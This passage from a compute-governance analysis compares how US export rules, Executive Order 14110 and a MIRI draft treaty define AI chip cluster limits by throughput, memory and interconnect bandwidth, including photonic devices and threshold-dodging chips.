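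Two of the limits apply to clusters. The interim rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which amounts to 300 B200s, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The MIRI draft uses 253,184 TPP to define a "covered chip cluster". Scher and colleagues give three examples that would each count: one 72-GPU Nvidia rack, three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384.

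Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and gives no figure for computing capacity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the "precursor" traits that the bill would also ban, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Developers would have to submit plans to a new federal department before building advanced systems. The department would write the detailed rules, and might then want a computing threshold to decide who must submit a plan.

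The next table converts four limits into numbers of devices. The first T100 column uses the planned 4-bit speed (a TPP of 1.88 million per device), and the second uses only the 16-bit speed (a TPP of 3,200).

| Limit | In H100s | In T100s rated at 4 bits | In T100s rated at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 at 16 bits | 213 | 500,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: about 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | 420 | 247,000 |
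| November 2026 rule: 12 million TPP | 758 | 6.4 | 3,750 |
| MIRI draft: 253,184 TPP | 16 | 0.13 | 79 |

The two T100 columns differ by a factor of almost 600 for each limit written in TPP. They differ by a factor of more than 2,300 for the executive order, because it gave 4-bit operations full weight. Using TPP makes the gap between precisions four times smaller, but we can't use it to determine how much training a T100 could do.

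### Measuring the speed of a device

The American rule uses a chip's highest theoretically possible speed, which it assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For a digital chip, the theoretical peak is easy to check, because it equals the number of multiplying circuits times the work each does per clock cycle times the clock rate. Using the manufacturer's claims also discourages exaggeration, since a company that inflates its figures to attract customers gets a higher rating and a stricter licence. But a manufacturer could respond by publishing only modest figures, or by leaving out the precision at which its chip scores highest.

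A benchmark measures how a device performs on a real task. MLPerf, the industry's best-known set of benchmarks, times how long a system takes to train a particular model. This is closer to what a regulator cares about than peak speed is, since large training runs usually reach only 30 to 50% of the peak. But the result depends on the software as well as the chip. Companies normally tune their software to get the best score, and if a low score let them build a larger cluster, they would have a reason to leave it untuned. Peak speed doesn't depend on tuning, so it is a better basis for a limit, even though it overstates the work a cluster will do.

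A laboratory can check the maker's claims. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to pick and test a sample from every shipment before it leaves for China. The laboratory checks the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth. It must have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. CNAS points out that the testing also brings the chips through the United States, where the government can collect a 25% import tariff on them.

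The laboratory must confirm that each figure is at or below the one in the application. This is harder than confirming that a chip can reach its advertised speed, because a slow result might only mean that the maker has switched something off. The rule helps officials somewhat by requiring applicants to state the chip's power consumption at its highest TPP and explain any change in its specifications since it first went on sale.

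The peak number of operations is as easy to calculate for an analog or photonic device as for a digital one. The bit length is hard to determine, because a converter may output 8-bit numbers of which only 5 or 6 bits are accurate.

The TPP of Zhou and colleagues' photonic chip depends heavily on which of its results is used. Its headline speed gives a TPP of 36,000, or 2.3 H100s. Its more accurate 7-bit result, which used far fewer channels, gives a TPP of about 110, less than a hundredth of an H100. Both are peak figures, and a manufacturer could honestly advertise either.

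A fair test would measure speed and accuracy at the same time, so that a maker couldn't quote the speed from one experiment and the precision from another. The tester would run the whole array at full speed on matrices with known answers and measure the error. If the typical error were one sixty-fourth of the full range, the device would have about 6 accurate bits, and every halving of the error would add one more. The regulator would use the number of accurate bits in the formula.

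The US Bureau of Industry and Security already lists analog-to-digital converters by resolution and speed together. The threshold is 200 million readings per second for a converter with at least 8 but fewer than 12 bits, and falls to 2.5 million for one with more than 14 bits. Since all the results of an analog accelerator pass through its converters, a regulator could use their number, speed and resolution to check its claimed throughput.

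The export entry for AI chips is less clear about analog devices. Its notes list "in-memory processors" as an example, which could include analog chips that multiply inside their memory. To be sure of covering them, a drafter would still have to remove the word "digital" from the entry and specify how to measure bit length.

### Chips designed to stay under a threshold

The 2023 export rule set thresholds for individual chips, and Nvidia soon sold products that fell just below them. A chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres needed no licence if its TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, and the RTX 4090 D, which the company introduced for China, has about 4,700.

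For data-centre chips the rule added a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needed no licence if its density was below 3.2. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

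The density test works badly for photonic hardware because it counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which advanced factories make. PACE's control chip uses a 28-nanometre process with flat transistors, so its area would count as zero and its density could not be calculated. Drafters would need a different test to stop makers from splitting photonic devices into smaller ones.

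Designing a chip to fall below a threshold matters less when the limit applies to a cluster's total throughput. The RTX 4090 D falls below a threshold of 4,800 per chip, but each one still adds 4,700 to the cluster's total. A cluster could include about 12% more of them than RTX 4090s under the same limit, but its total throughput would be no higher. This only works if the total includes chips too slow to need an export licence.

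*The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, describes a weakness that adding up TPP does not fix. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP, but it is 20% faster at inference. When a language model writes an answer, the hardware has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory for each new word. An H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model 48 times per second. The H20's memory delivers 4,000, enough for 57 reads. The arithmetic takes much less time than the reading, so the H20's slow processor doesn't limit its speed.

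By TPP, almost seven H20s equal one H100. That is about right for a training run limited by arithmetic, but seven H20s can generate as much text as eight H100s, so a throughput cap would undercount them about eightfold for that work. This matters for training too, because developers now improve models partly by having them generate many answers and learn from the good ones. IFP argues that inference has become central to training and that export controls have not kept up.

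In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and applied the same requirement to other chips with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. It let sales resume later that year.

Rules for individual chips also have less effect when buyers can connect as many as they like. In a separate analysis, IFP argues that what matters for a cluster is performance per dollar. It estimates that chips of the H100's generation give about 70% as much training performance per dollar as Nvidia's next generation. A buyer with access only to the older chips could therefore build an equally fast cluster for about 1.4 times the price. A cap on the cluster's total throughput would set the same limit for buyers of either generation.

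### Adding a limit on memory

The obvious way to address the H20 is to limit memory as well as throughput. The January 2026 rule does this using memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory, while the MIRI draft uses memory capacity, which is how much data all the devices in a cluster can hold together.

The bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second allows the H200, at about 4,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 6,000. The MI325X also has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. The government set the thresholds slightly above existing products, which leaves chipmakers little room to sell China anything faster.

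The January rule also requires any bandwidth between a chip and its memory to count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, wherever the memory is, so a maker can't keep a connection out of both totals by moving the memory to another board. But the limit covers only DRAM, which sits in chips separate from the processor. The rule doesn't count memory on the processor itself, where IBM's NorthPole cards hold a model. The planned T100 would exceed the limit, since Neurophos expects its main memory to deliver 20,000 gigabytes per second.

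MIRI's earlier treaty text defined a covered cluster only by throughput. That text is on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book by two MIRI researchers. The revised draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The memory limit makes distributed training harder because it restricts the size of the model each small cluster can hold. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. Under the earlier text, an owner could have connected 106 H20s without going over 16 H100-equivalents. Those chips would have had about 10,000 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model eight times as large.

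This table shows how many devices of each type an owner could connect under each of MIRI's two limits. Both limits apply, so the smaller number is the maximum.

| Device | H100-equivalents each | Memory each (gigabytes) | Most devices by throughput | Most devices by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 192 | 6 | 6 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
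| T100 rated at 16 bits | 0.2 | 768 | 79 | 1 |
| T100 rated at 4 bits | 119 | 768 | 0 | 1 |

The memory limit makes the dispute about the T100's precision much less important. The throughput limit alone would allow 79 T100s or none, depending on the rating. With the memory limit, anyone could connect at most one. Memory is also easier to measure than analog throughput, because a gigabyte is the same on any device and a tester can fill the memory and read it back.

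But the memory limit also affects ordinary GPUs. A cluster could have nine H200s, but a tenth H200 would put it over the limit, even though H200s do no more arithmetic than H100s. Memory per device has been growing, so this may become the limit that restricts most owners. If a device had very little memory and very high throughput, the memory limit would have no effect, and the cap would again depend on the device's throughput rating.

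MIRI's rule covers a cluster that exceeds either the throughput limit or the memory limit. If a cluster had to exceed both, 106 H20s would not be covered because their throughput is too low, and neither would a cluster of very fast devices with little memory. The owner of the fast devices might still be able to train a large model by moving data in and out of slower storage, though training would take longer.

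### When one ordinary device exceeds the limit

A fixed limit on total throughput covers more people as devices get faster. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.41-fold a year, device speed doubles about every two years. A single GPU would then equal 16 H100s around 2030, about eight years after the H100 came out, and anyone who installed one would reach MIRI's limit. Consumer hardware would take longer, because MIRI rates an H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most of it. It would need to become 48 to 160 times as fast, which would take 11 to 15 years at the same rate. A single device could reach the limit much sooner if a photonic design succeeds. One T100, rated at 4 bits, would be seven times over the limit.

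MIRI's definition refers to a "set" of chips, so a lawyer might argue that one chip isn't a set. A drafter could prevent the argument by writing "one or more".

American regulators faced a similar problem with computer exports, which they used to control by rating computers on composite theoretical performance (CTP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why a group of government departments dropped it. CTP rated cheap computers with ordinary microprocessors as equal to specially built machines such as vector supercomputers, which mattered more for national security. It also counted operations on short numbers. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and weights vector processors three times as heavily as others.

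The officials kept a throughput limit but changed what counted towards it. That worked because they could identify a feature that distinguished the machines they worried about from the rest. Such a feature is harder to find for AI training, because gaming GPUs and data-centre GPUs do the same arithmetic, often in the same formats, and differ mostly in memory and interconnect.

The best argument for keeping the limit on total throughput unchanged as devices get faster is that the danger comes from the training run. If one device were fast enough for a forbidden run, exempting it because it is small or widely owned would allow what the limit was supposed to prevent. Better algorithms strengthen this argument, since they let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues would let an international technical body change their limit.

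This answer justifies the limit but doesn't make it enforceable. Governments can inspect data centres, but not every home with a fast computer. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would track all new AI chips from the start of production, factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them, and the treaty's governing council could cap the number made each year. Governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of single chips above one H100-equivalent. Consumer hardware would reach that level in roughly three to seven years at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates. The treaty could therefore keep the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, but people might have to register faster home computers or do without them.

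If a chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more but its maker did not design or market it for data centres, the 2023 export rule may let the exporter use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing instead of applying for a full licence. A drafter could adapt this to clusters by asking the owner of a single fast device only to register it, and keeping licences and inspections for larger systems. Relying on the maker's intended use is a weakness because customers have already connected large numbers of gaming GPUs to train AI models.

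## Limiting interconnect capacity

Training AI models on gaming GPUs requires connecting large numbers of them, so a regulator could limit the connections instead of the devices. Owners could then keep all their hardware and use it to run trained models, which needs little traffic between groups of devices. But "interconnect capacity" can mean the bandwidth of each device, the bandwidth leaving a group of devices, or the capacity of the whole network, and a limit on one may leave the other two unrestricted.

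### What a rule could measure

Bandwidth per device is the amount of data that one device can send and receive each second. An H100 is rated at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, inside the server, and 50 gigabytes per second through a typical 400-gigabit network port. Nvidia's NVLink figure adds up both directions, while makers of network equipment count only one, so NVLink is nine times as fast as the port in each direction. A limit that doesn't specify whether it covers one direction or both is ambiguous by a factor of two.

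A rule could instead limit the bandwidth leaving a pod, a group of devices with fast links to each other and slow or no links to anything outside. The owner could still make the links inside the pod as fast as the hardware allows.

The simplest measure of a whole network's capacity is the sum of all its ports, but that sum doesn't depend on how the cables run. Engineers therefore use *bisection bandwidth*, which is the total capacity of the links between two equal halves of the cluster, divided in whichever way makes that total smallest. Suppose eight devices have one 400-gigabit port each, for a total of 3,200 gigabits per second. If all eight plug into one switch, any four can send to the other four at full speed, so the bisection bandwidth is 1,600 gigabits per second. If four plug into one switch and four into another, with a single 400-gigabit cable between the switches, the bisection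 bandwidth is only 400 gigabits per second.

Inspectors can read a device's bandwidth from its data sheet and from the labels on its network cards and cables. They can also test it by timing how long two devices take to exchange a known amount of data. As with tests of throughput, a slow result proves little, so the rated bandwidth is the safer basis for a limit. For a pod, inspectors have to find every cable that leads out, including those for storage and maintenance, and add up their ratings. A meter on each port could record how much data actually passes.

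Verifying a cluster's bisection bandwidth requires an inventory of its switches as well as a wiring plan. Suppose a cluster has 2,048 devices and switches with 64 ports each. To let any half of the devices send to the other half at full speed, the builder needs 64 switches connected directly to the devices and another 32 to connect those switches to each other. If inspectors find only 16 of these connecting switches, they know that the network has at most half the full bisection bandwidth.

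Some connections don't appear in such an inventory. The GPUs in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can exchange about 130 terabytes per second over NVLink, and a count of ordinary network ports would miss all of that capacity. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that no single component can report the layout of a cluster, because a switch has information only about the equipment plugged into it, and a server's processor only about its own ports. Management software can map the entire cluster, but they doubt that regulators could rely on software that an owner might alter cheaply.

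### The American limit on bandwidth per device

The United States has tried a test based on bandwidth per device and dropped it. Under the October 2022 control on AI chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP and had a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. That rate counted both directions and every connection except those to memory chips such as DRAM. BIS used the highest rate the maker claimed, as it later did for TPP. The control also covered chips "programmable to have" the rate, so a maker could not avoid it by slowing a chip's links with a setting the buyer could reverse.

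Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, with a score of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia soon began selling the A800 in China, with the same computing performance but only 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. The H800 followed in 2023, also with 400, compared with the H100's 900. Including the connection to the server's processor, the A800 had roughly 460 gigabytes per second and the H800 roughly 530. The restrictions applied only to chips that met both criteria, so missing the interconnect criterion exempted the A800 and H800.

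The same rule had a lower tier, for which meeting either of two thresholds was enough. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* gives these thresholds as 8 trillion operations per second and a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes per second. The A800 and H800 were well inside this tier, but it required licences only for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

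Slower links did not stop Chinese companies from training large models. DeepSeek trained V3, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have less than half the NVLink bandwidth of H100s. The run might have been quicker or cheaper with H100s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the bandwidth criterion. In its press release, BIS cited public comments, recent developments in technology, and a review of how the earlier rule had affected national security. It wrote in the Federal Register that it had learned that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The same rule added the performance density test. The law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the two changes together as a response to workarounds.

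The official documents are not entirely consistent about whether the parameter was kept. When a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to define the transfer rate more precisely, BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter and clarifying the notes. But the new entry contains no such parameter, and BIS states in its press release that it removed "interconnect bandwidth". The United States controlled interconnect again with the H20 decision of April 2025, and this time high bandwidth to memory or to other chips was enough by itself to bring a chip under control.

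The 2022 rule was better than its successor at counting photonic operations but worse at covering photonic accelerators with slow interconnects. BIS counted operations by units "using photonics or non-linear optics" and weighted every analog operation as 8 bits, which avoided arguments about accuracy. The planned T100 would have scored about 3.8 million by that method, nearly 800 times the threshold. But a photonic accelerator that connected only through a standard server slot, as Q.ANT's card does, would have needed no licence for China, because its transfer rate would have been far below 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect criterion assumed that a chip is dangerous only if it can exchange data quickly with others, and that assumption becomes weaker as one chip can do more work alone.

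### The fixed set

In the same 2023 document, BIS asked the public about limiting the bandwidth that leaves a pod, an idea researchers later called the *fixed set*. BIS's example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could communicate at high speed with one another, but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside, in at least one direction. Such a product could be exempt from the export control. Limiting one direction could be enough because devices that train together must both send and receive.

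BIS suggested that each device could hold a secret cryptographic key in a tamper-resistant part of the chip. Each device would sign its messages with its key and accept high-speed traffic only from members of its own set. O'Gara and colleagues add that devices should test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any.

This makes repairs difficult. Devices in large clusters fail fairly often, and an owner who replaces one has to get the new device admitted to the set without creating a way to admit additional devices. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question, along with the right size of a pod and the right limit on outside traffic. Their alternative, an adjustable cap, might require encrypting everything that leaves a chip, with a regulator controlling who receives the keys. The H100 already has dedicated hardware for encrypting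 traffic between it and the server's processor, but a chip would probably need the same for NVLink.

Scher and Thiergart propose a version that works with chips already in use. Inspectors would install networking equipment with a physical switch between slow and normal speeds. They would check the switch's position during visits and with security cameras, and would monitor the supply of approved cables. Each pod might also sit in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

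The equipment is easy to install and remove, so a government that left the agreement could quickly reconnect its pods. Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran.

### How Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters. Most of its main training run used groups of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model per group, so they set the pod size at 128 H100s. A pod that size can also run the finished model efficiently. The pod's bandwidth to the outside then has to be high enough for running the model but too low for training it with other pods.

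They began with training, where pods that each hold a copy of the model have to combine their gradients after every batch. A gradient of 405 billion entries at two bytes each is about 810 gigabytes, which each pod has to both send and receive. They estimated that a pod finishes a batch in 6.2 seconds, which agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a batch of 131,072 tokens at about 40% utilisation. Each pod therefore needs about 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction.

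When a pod runs the finished model, only tokens have to cross its boundary. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported that 16 H100s could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At the same rate, 128 H100s would read 40,000 tokens per second, which takes 85 kilobytes per second. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second. As a check, a calculation of how fast a pod takes in tokens during training gives 45 kilobytes per second.

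Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as running the model. Scher and Thiergart divided the training figure by 10,000 to allow for training methods that communicate less, which left 13.1 megabytes per second. They then set the limit at 125 kilobytes per second, or 1 megabit per second, which would make even such a run about a hundred times slower. This is still enough to run the model, which requires 85 kilobytes per second.

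A limit that low would need exceptions, because loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. Loading takes about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, so the connection could be open only briefly each time.

They present the limit as an illustration and list several weaknesses. The largest weakness in the estimate for running models is that they extrapolated from 16 H100s to 128, although the number of tokens each device handles probably changes with pod size. Images and sound may need more bandwidth than text. Techniques that make models run faster would also raise traffic. They would respond to such techniques by making pods smaller. They call the allowance of 10,000 rough and had no access to companies' private data.

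The calculation also assumes that each pod holds a complete copy of the model. If the layers were spread over several pods, activations would cross the boundary instead of gradients. For this model, activations take about 31,000 times as much bandwidth as the tokens they represent, or 1.4 gigabytes per second. That is a small fraction of what the gradients need, but 11,000 times the proposed limit. Scher and Thiergart say a properly set limit would have to account for every way of dividing the work.

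BIS's example limit of 1 gigabyte per second is 8,000 times higher than their limit of 125 kilobytes per second. It would slow an ordinary training run with Llama's pods about 130-fold, but it has almost no margin beyond that. Training methods that need less communication weaken every bandwidth limit, and researchers are still improving these methods.

### The same pod with faster devices

The limit on outside bandwidth works only if a pod cannot do the forbidden run by itself. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take about 63 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer has to combine many pods. If the devices were a hundred times as fast, one pod could finish the run in 229 days without an outside link.

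| Device speed (H100 = 1) | Throughput of 128 devices, in H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Devices in a pod limited to 128 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 229 days | 63 years | 128 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 23 days | 6.3 years | 12 |
| 100 | 12,800 | 2.3 days | 229 days | 1 |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. A single pod of the fastest devices in the table would have four-fifths of that cluster's throughput and still comply with a limit of 128 devices and 1 megabit per second.

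Memory makes this somewhat harder for the developer, but not enough to make the limit effective. With 80 gigabytes per device, 128 devices have about 10 terabytes, enough to train a model with 640 billion parameters. That is larger than Llama 3.1 405B but smaller than the two-trillion-parameter model that Epoch AI's rule would suggest for 10²⁶ FLOP. A pod could hold the two-trillion-parameter model if each device had 250 gigabytes, and Neurophos plans three times as much for the T100. The links inside the pod would also have to be fast enough to keep the faster devices busy, but a fixed set does not restrict those links.

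Even with ordinary H100s, a 128-device pod is too large for the strictest proposals. MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the pod's size. Under the draft's assumptions, the pod would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

Drafters can repair the pod limit by stating pod size in throughput. The table's last column shows how many devices a pod could have if it were limited to 128 H100-equivalents. The outside bandwidth would still matter, because one pod would need 63 years for the run whatever devices it used. But a throughput limit brings back the problem of rating new hardware. It allows one T100 per pod if the T100 counts at its planned 4-bit speed, and 633 if it counts only at its 16-bit speed.

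Faster devices would also make the limit of 1 megabit per second too low for lawful use. A pod that reads prompts a hundred times as fast needs 8.5 megabytes of tokens per second. The limit would allow only about 1.5% of that, so owners would have good reason to ask for more bandwidth. If the pod's total throughput stayed at 128 H100-equivalents, it would need roughly the same number of tokens per second as before, which is another reason to define a pod by its total throughput.

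Neurophos plans to have T100s read prompts for neighbouring GPUs. The T100s would have to send more than tokens, because the GPUs need the intermediate results for every token of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 405B, these results take up about half a megabyte per token, so a connection of 1 megabit per second would take four seconds to send the results for one token. Both kinds of hardware would therefore have to be in the same pod, and the regulator would have to rate them together.

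A cap on bandwidth per device would slow fast devices more than H100s if one model had to be split across them, but would not affect them if each had enough memory for the whole model. A cap on total network capacity would become looser as devices got faster, since a cluster with a hundredth of the devices has about a hundredth of the ports.

### Deciding what counts as one cluster

Rules also use bandwidth to decide which devices form a cluster, before applying a limit in another unit. Executive Order 14110 counted machines in one data centre as a cluster if networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster. Without that word, an owner could have argued that machines with no direct link were separate.

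In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which set out detailed reporting requirements to carry out the order. The proposal raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024). A higher threshold covers fewer clusters, because machines on slower networks no longer count as connected. The new threshold was between the 200-gigabit ports common in A100 clusters and the 400-gigabit ports common in H100 clusters, so it might have exempted many older systems. BIS had not finalized the proposal when the order lapsed.

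A bandwidth threshold of 300 gigabits per second is ambiguous unless the rule specifies whether to measure it per server or per chip. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on a British supercomputer for AI research, describes servers with four Nvidia chips each and 800 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per server, or 200 per chip. Such a network is well above the threshold if measured per server but below it if measured per chip. The machine is much too small to have reached the order's computing threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, but a larger one built the same way could have been either a reportable cluster or a collection of exempt servers, depending on how the bandwidth was measured.

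The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second between separate servers. Scher and colleagues chose this figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not become part of a cluster by going online. The threshold applies to the total bandwidth between all the servers in a group, which is stricter than applying it to each cable.

The treaty would count AI chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between them exceeds the threshold, or if their owner has networked them to work together. An owner therefore could not divide a data centre into many small clusters by unplugging cables, and several fixed-set pods in one building would count as a single cluster, however slow the links between them.

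The next table shows how long it would take to send one gradient for Llama 3.1 405B at each of these bandwidths. Meta's pods produced a new gradient about every six seconds.

| Bandwidth | Where the figure comes from | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | Scher and Thiergart's limit on traffic leaving a pod | 75 days |
| 8 gigabits per second | BIS's example of a fixed set | 14 minutes |
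| 25 gigabits per second | MIRI draft's line for one cluster | 4 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | Executive Order 14110's line for one cluster | 65 seconds |
| 300 gigabits per second | BIS's 2024 proposal | 22 seconds |

The last three figures are much higher than a limit meant to prevent joint training would be. They identify clusters whose builders paid for fast networks, but would miss groups with slower networks that could still train a model together. A lower threshold would catch more of these groups but would also count unrelated computers as one cluster. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by applying its definition only to groups with more throughput or memory than 16 H100s.

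Faster devices could also make it unclear which clusters these definitions cover. About 1,000 devices, each a hundred times as fast as an H100, would reach the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. They might fit into a few racks and exchange most of their data over short-range links such as NVLink, which an owner could argue are not "data center networking". A drafter can avoid this argument by counting every kind of connection, or by treating devices in the same building as connected, as MIRI does.

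Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that interconnect bandwidth is too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause in AI development. They prefer FLOP or FLOP/s and would use bandwidth only for secondary checks. The American rule of November 2026 has no bandwidth threshold for grouping sites and depends only on whether linked data centres operate as a whole. That test will not become outdated as networks get faster, but officials have to find out how the owner uses the sites, which port labels don't show.

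## Combining the measures and revising them as devices improve

Once a regulator has decided which devices form one cluster, it still has to decide how large the cluster may be. Each kind of cap has a gap, and the gaps are easiest to compare by applying all the caps to the same clusters. Suppose the regulator is considering three caps: 10,000 devices, 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 1 petabit per second (Pbit/s, a million gigabits per second) of total port capacity.

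Suppose three developers each own a cluster with one 400-gigabit port per device. The H100 cluster has 29,300 H100s, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days. The fast cluster has 293 devices, each a hundred times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. The low-precision cluster has 100 servers of eight devices. Each server runs at 2,000 petaFLOPS at 4 bits and 1.6 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, the speeds Neurophos plans for its T100 server.

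| | H100 cluster | Fast cluster | Low-precision cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 29,300 | 293 | 800 |
| H100-equivalents | 29,300 | 29,300 | 50,600 at 4 bits, 162 at 16 bits |
| Total port capacity | 11.7 Pbit/s | 0.12 Pbit/s | 0.32 Pbit/s |
| Cap of 10,000 devices | Over | Under | Under |
| Cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Over | Over | Over if 4-bit operations count, otherwise under |
| Cap of 1 Pbit/s | Over | Under | Under |
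| Time for 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation | 100 days | 100 days | 14 days at 4 bits, 50 years at 16 bits |

These run times assume that memory and links are fast enough not to slow the devices down. Only the throughput cap rules out the fast cluster, which can do the same run as the H100 cluster. The link cap would let its owner expand to 2,500 devices, with the throughput of 250,000 H100s, and finish the run in 12 days.

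The low-precision cluster would exceed the throughput cap even if it had to do 16-bit work in 4-bit pieces. It would then match the throughput of about 12,600 H100s and take 231 days to finish the run. A regulator who ignores its 4-bit speed is therefore assuming that the optical cores are too inaccurate to do 16-bit work this way.

The link cap is also stricter on H100s than the other two caps, since 2,500 H100s reach it. For all three to allow 10,000 H100s, the link cap would have to be 4 Pbit/s. The result depends on which links count. If the rule included short-range links and each fast device had the NVLink speed of an H100, the fast cluster would total 1.17 Pbit/s and exceed the cap, but so would any cluster with more than 250 H100s.

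### Either/or, or both/and

A rule that combines several caps can cover every cluster that exceeds at least one of them (either/or) or only clusters that exceed all of them (both/and). With the three caps above, an either/or rule covers all three clusters if it counts 4-bit operations. A both/and rule covers only the H100 cluster.

A rule that covers clusters exceeding any one limit stays effective longer than a rule that covers only clusters exceeding every limit. Faster devices let a cluster do more computation while staying under the caps on device count and interconnect capacity. This does little harm under the first kind of rule, because the throughput cap still applies. Under the second kind, one outdated limit is enough to exempt a dangerous cluster. Nvidia's A800 chip escaped the 2022 American chip rule this way, by having slower links.

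An either/or rule would make inspectors spend time on clusters nobody worries about. A developer with 2,501 H100s would need a licence because of the link cap, despite having only a quarter of the permitted throughput. The owner of 10,001 IBM NorthPole cards would also need one, although those cards have too little memory to train a large model.

A rule that applies only when several conditions hold together makes sense if the harm cannot happen without all of them. Devices that cannot exchange data cannot train a model together, however many there are, so a limit can reasonably apply only to clusters that are both large and connected. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues works like this, although it offers more than one way to meet each condition. Such a rule still has to cover any single device that could do the forbidden run alone.

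### One precision or several

A drafter could rate all hardware at 16 bits, which is simple and would stop makers from inflating a rating with low-precision figures. But the low-precision cluster would then count as 162 H100s. If developers learned to train well in 4 bits, the rule would miss a cluster that can do 10²⁶ operations in two weeks.

Using each device's highest rating, as the American chip rules do, closes that gap. But a cluster that may be useful only for inference would then count as 50,600 H100s, more than 300 times as many as under its 16-bit rating.

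A compromise is to weight operations by the square of their bit length. A 4-bit operation would then count as a sixteenth of a 16-bit one, instead of a quarter as under TPP, because 16-bit work done in 4-bit pieces takes sixteen operations. This weighting produces the figure of 12,600 H100-equivalents for the low-precision cluster. However, an 8-bit operation would count as only a quarter of a 16-bit one, even though developers already train in 8 bits and get nearly as much from each operation. Separate caps for each precision would avoid this, but the regulator would have to keep more numbers up to date.

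Scher and colleagues measure the size of a training run, as opposed to a cluster, by its total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot reduce the total by changing number formats.

### Bandwidth in proportion to throughput

A rule could also limit bandwidth per unit of throughput. The H100 cluster has 400 gigabits per second of port capacity for each H100-equivalent, and the fast cluster has 4. The low-precision cluster has about 6 if its throughput is rated at 4-bit precision and about 2,000 if rated at 16-bit.

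A limit on the ratio of bandwidth to throughput doesn't need revising as devices improve, because the bandwidth it allows rises with throughput. Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 1 megabit per second for a pod of 128 H100s is about 8 kilobits per second per H100. If that ratio were the limit, a pod with ten times the throughput could send and receive ten times as much text.

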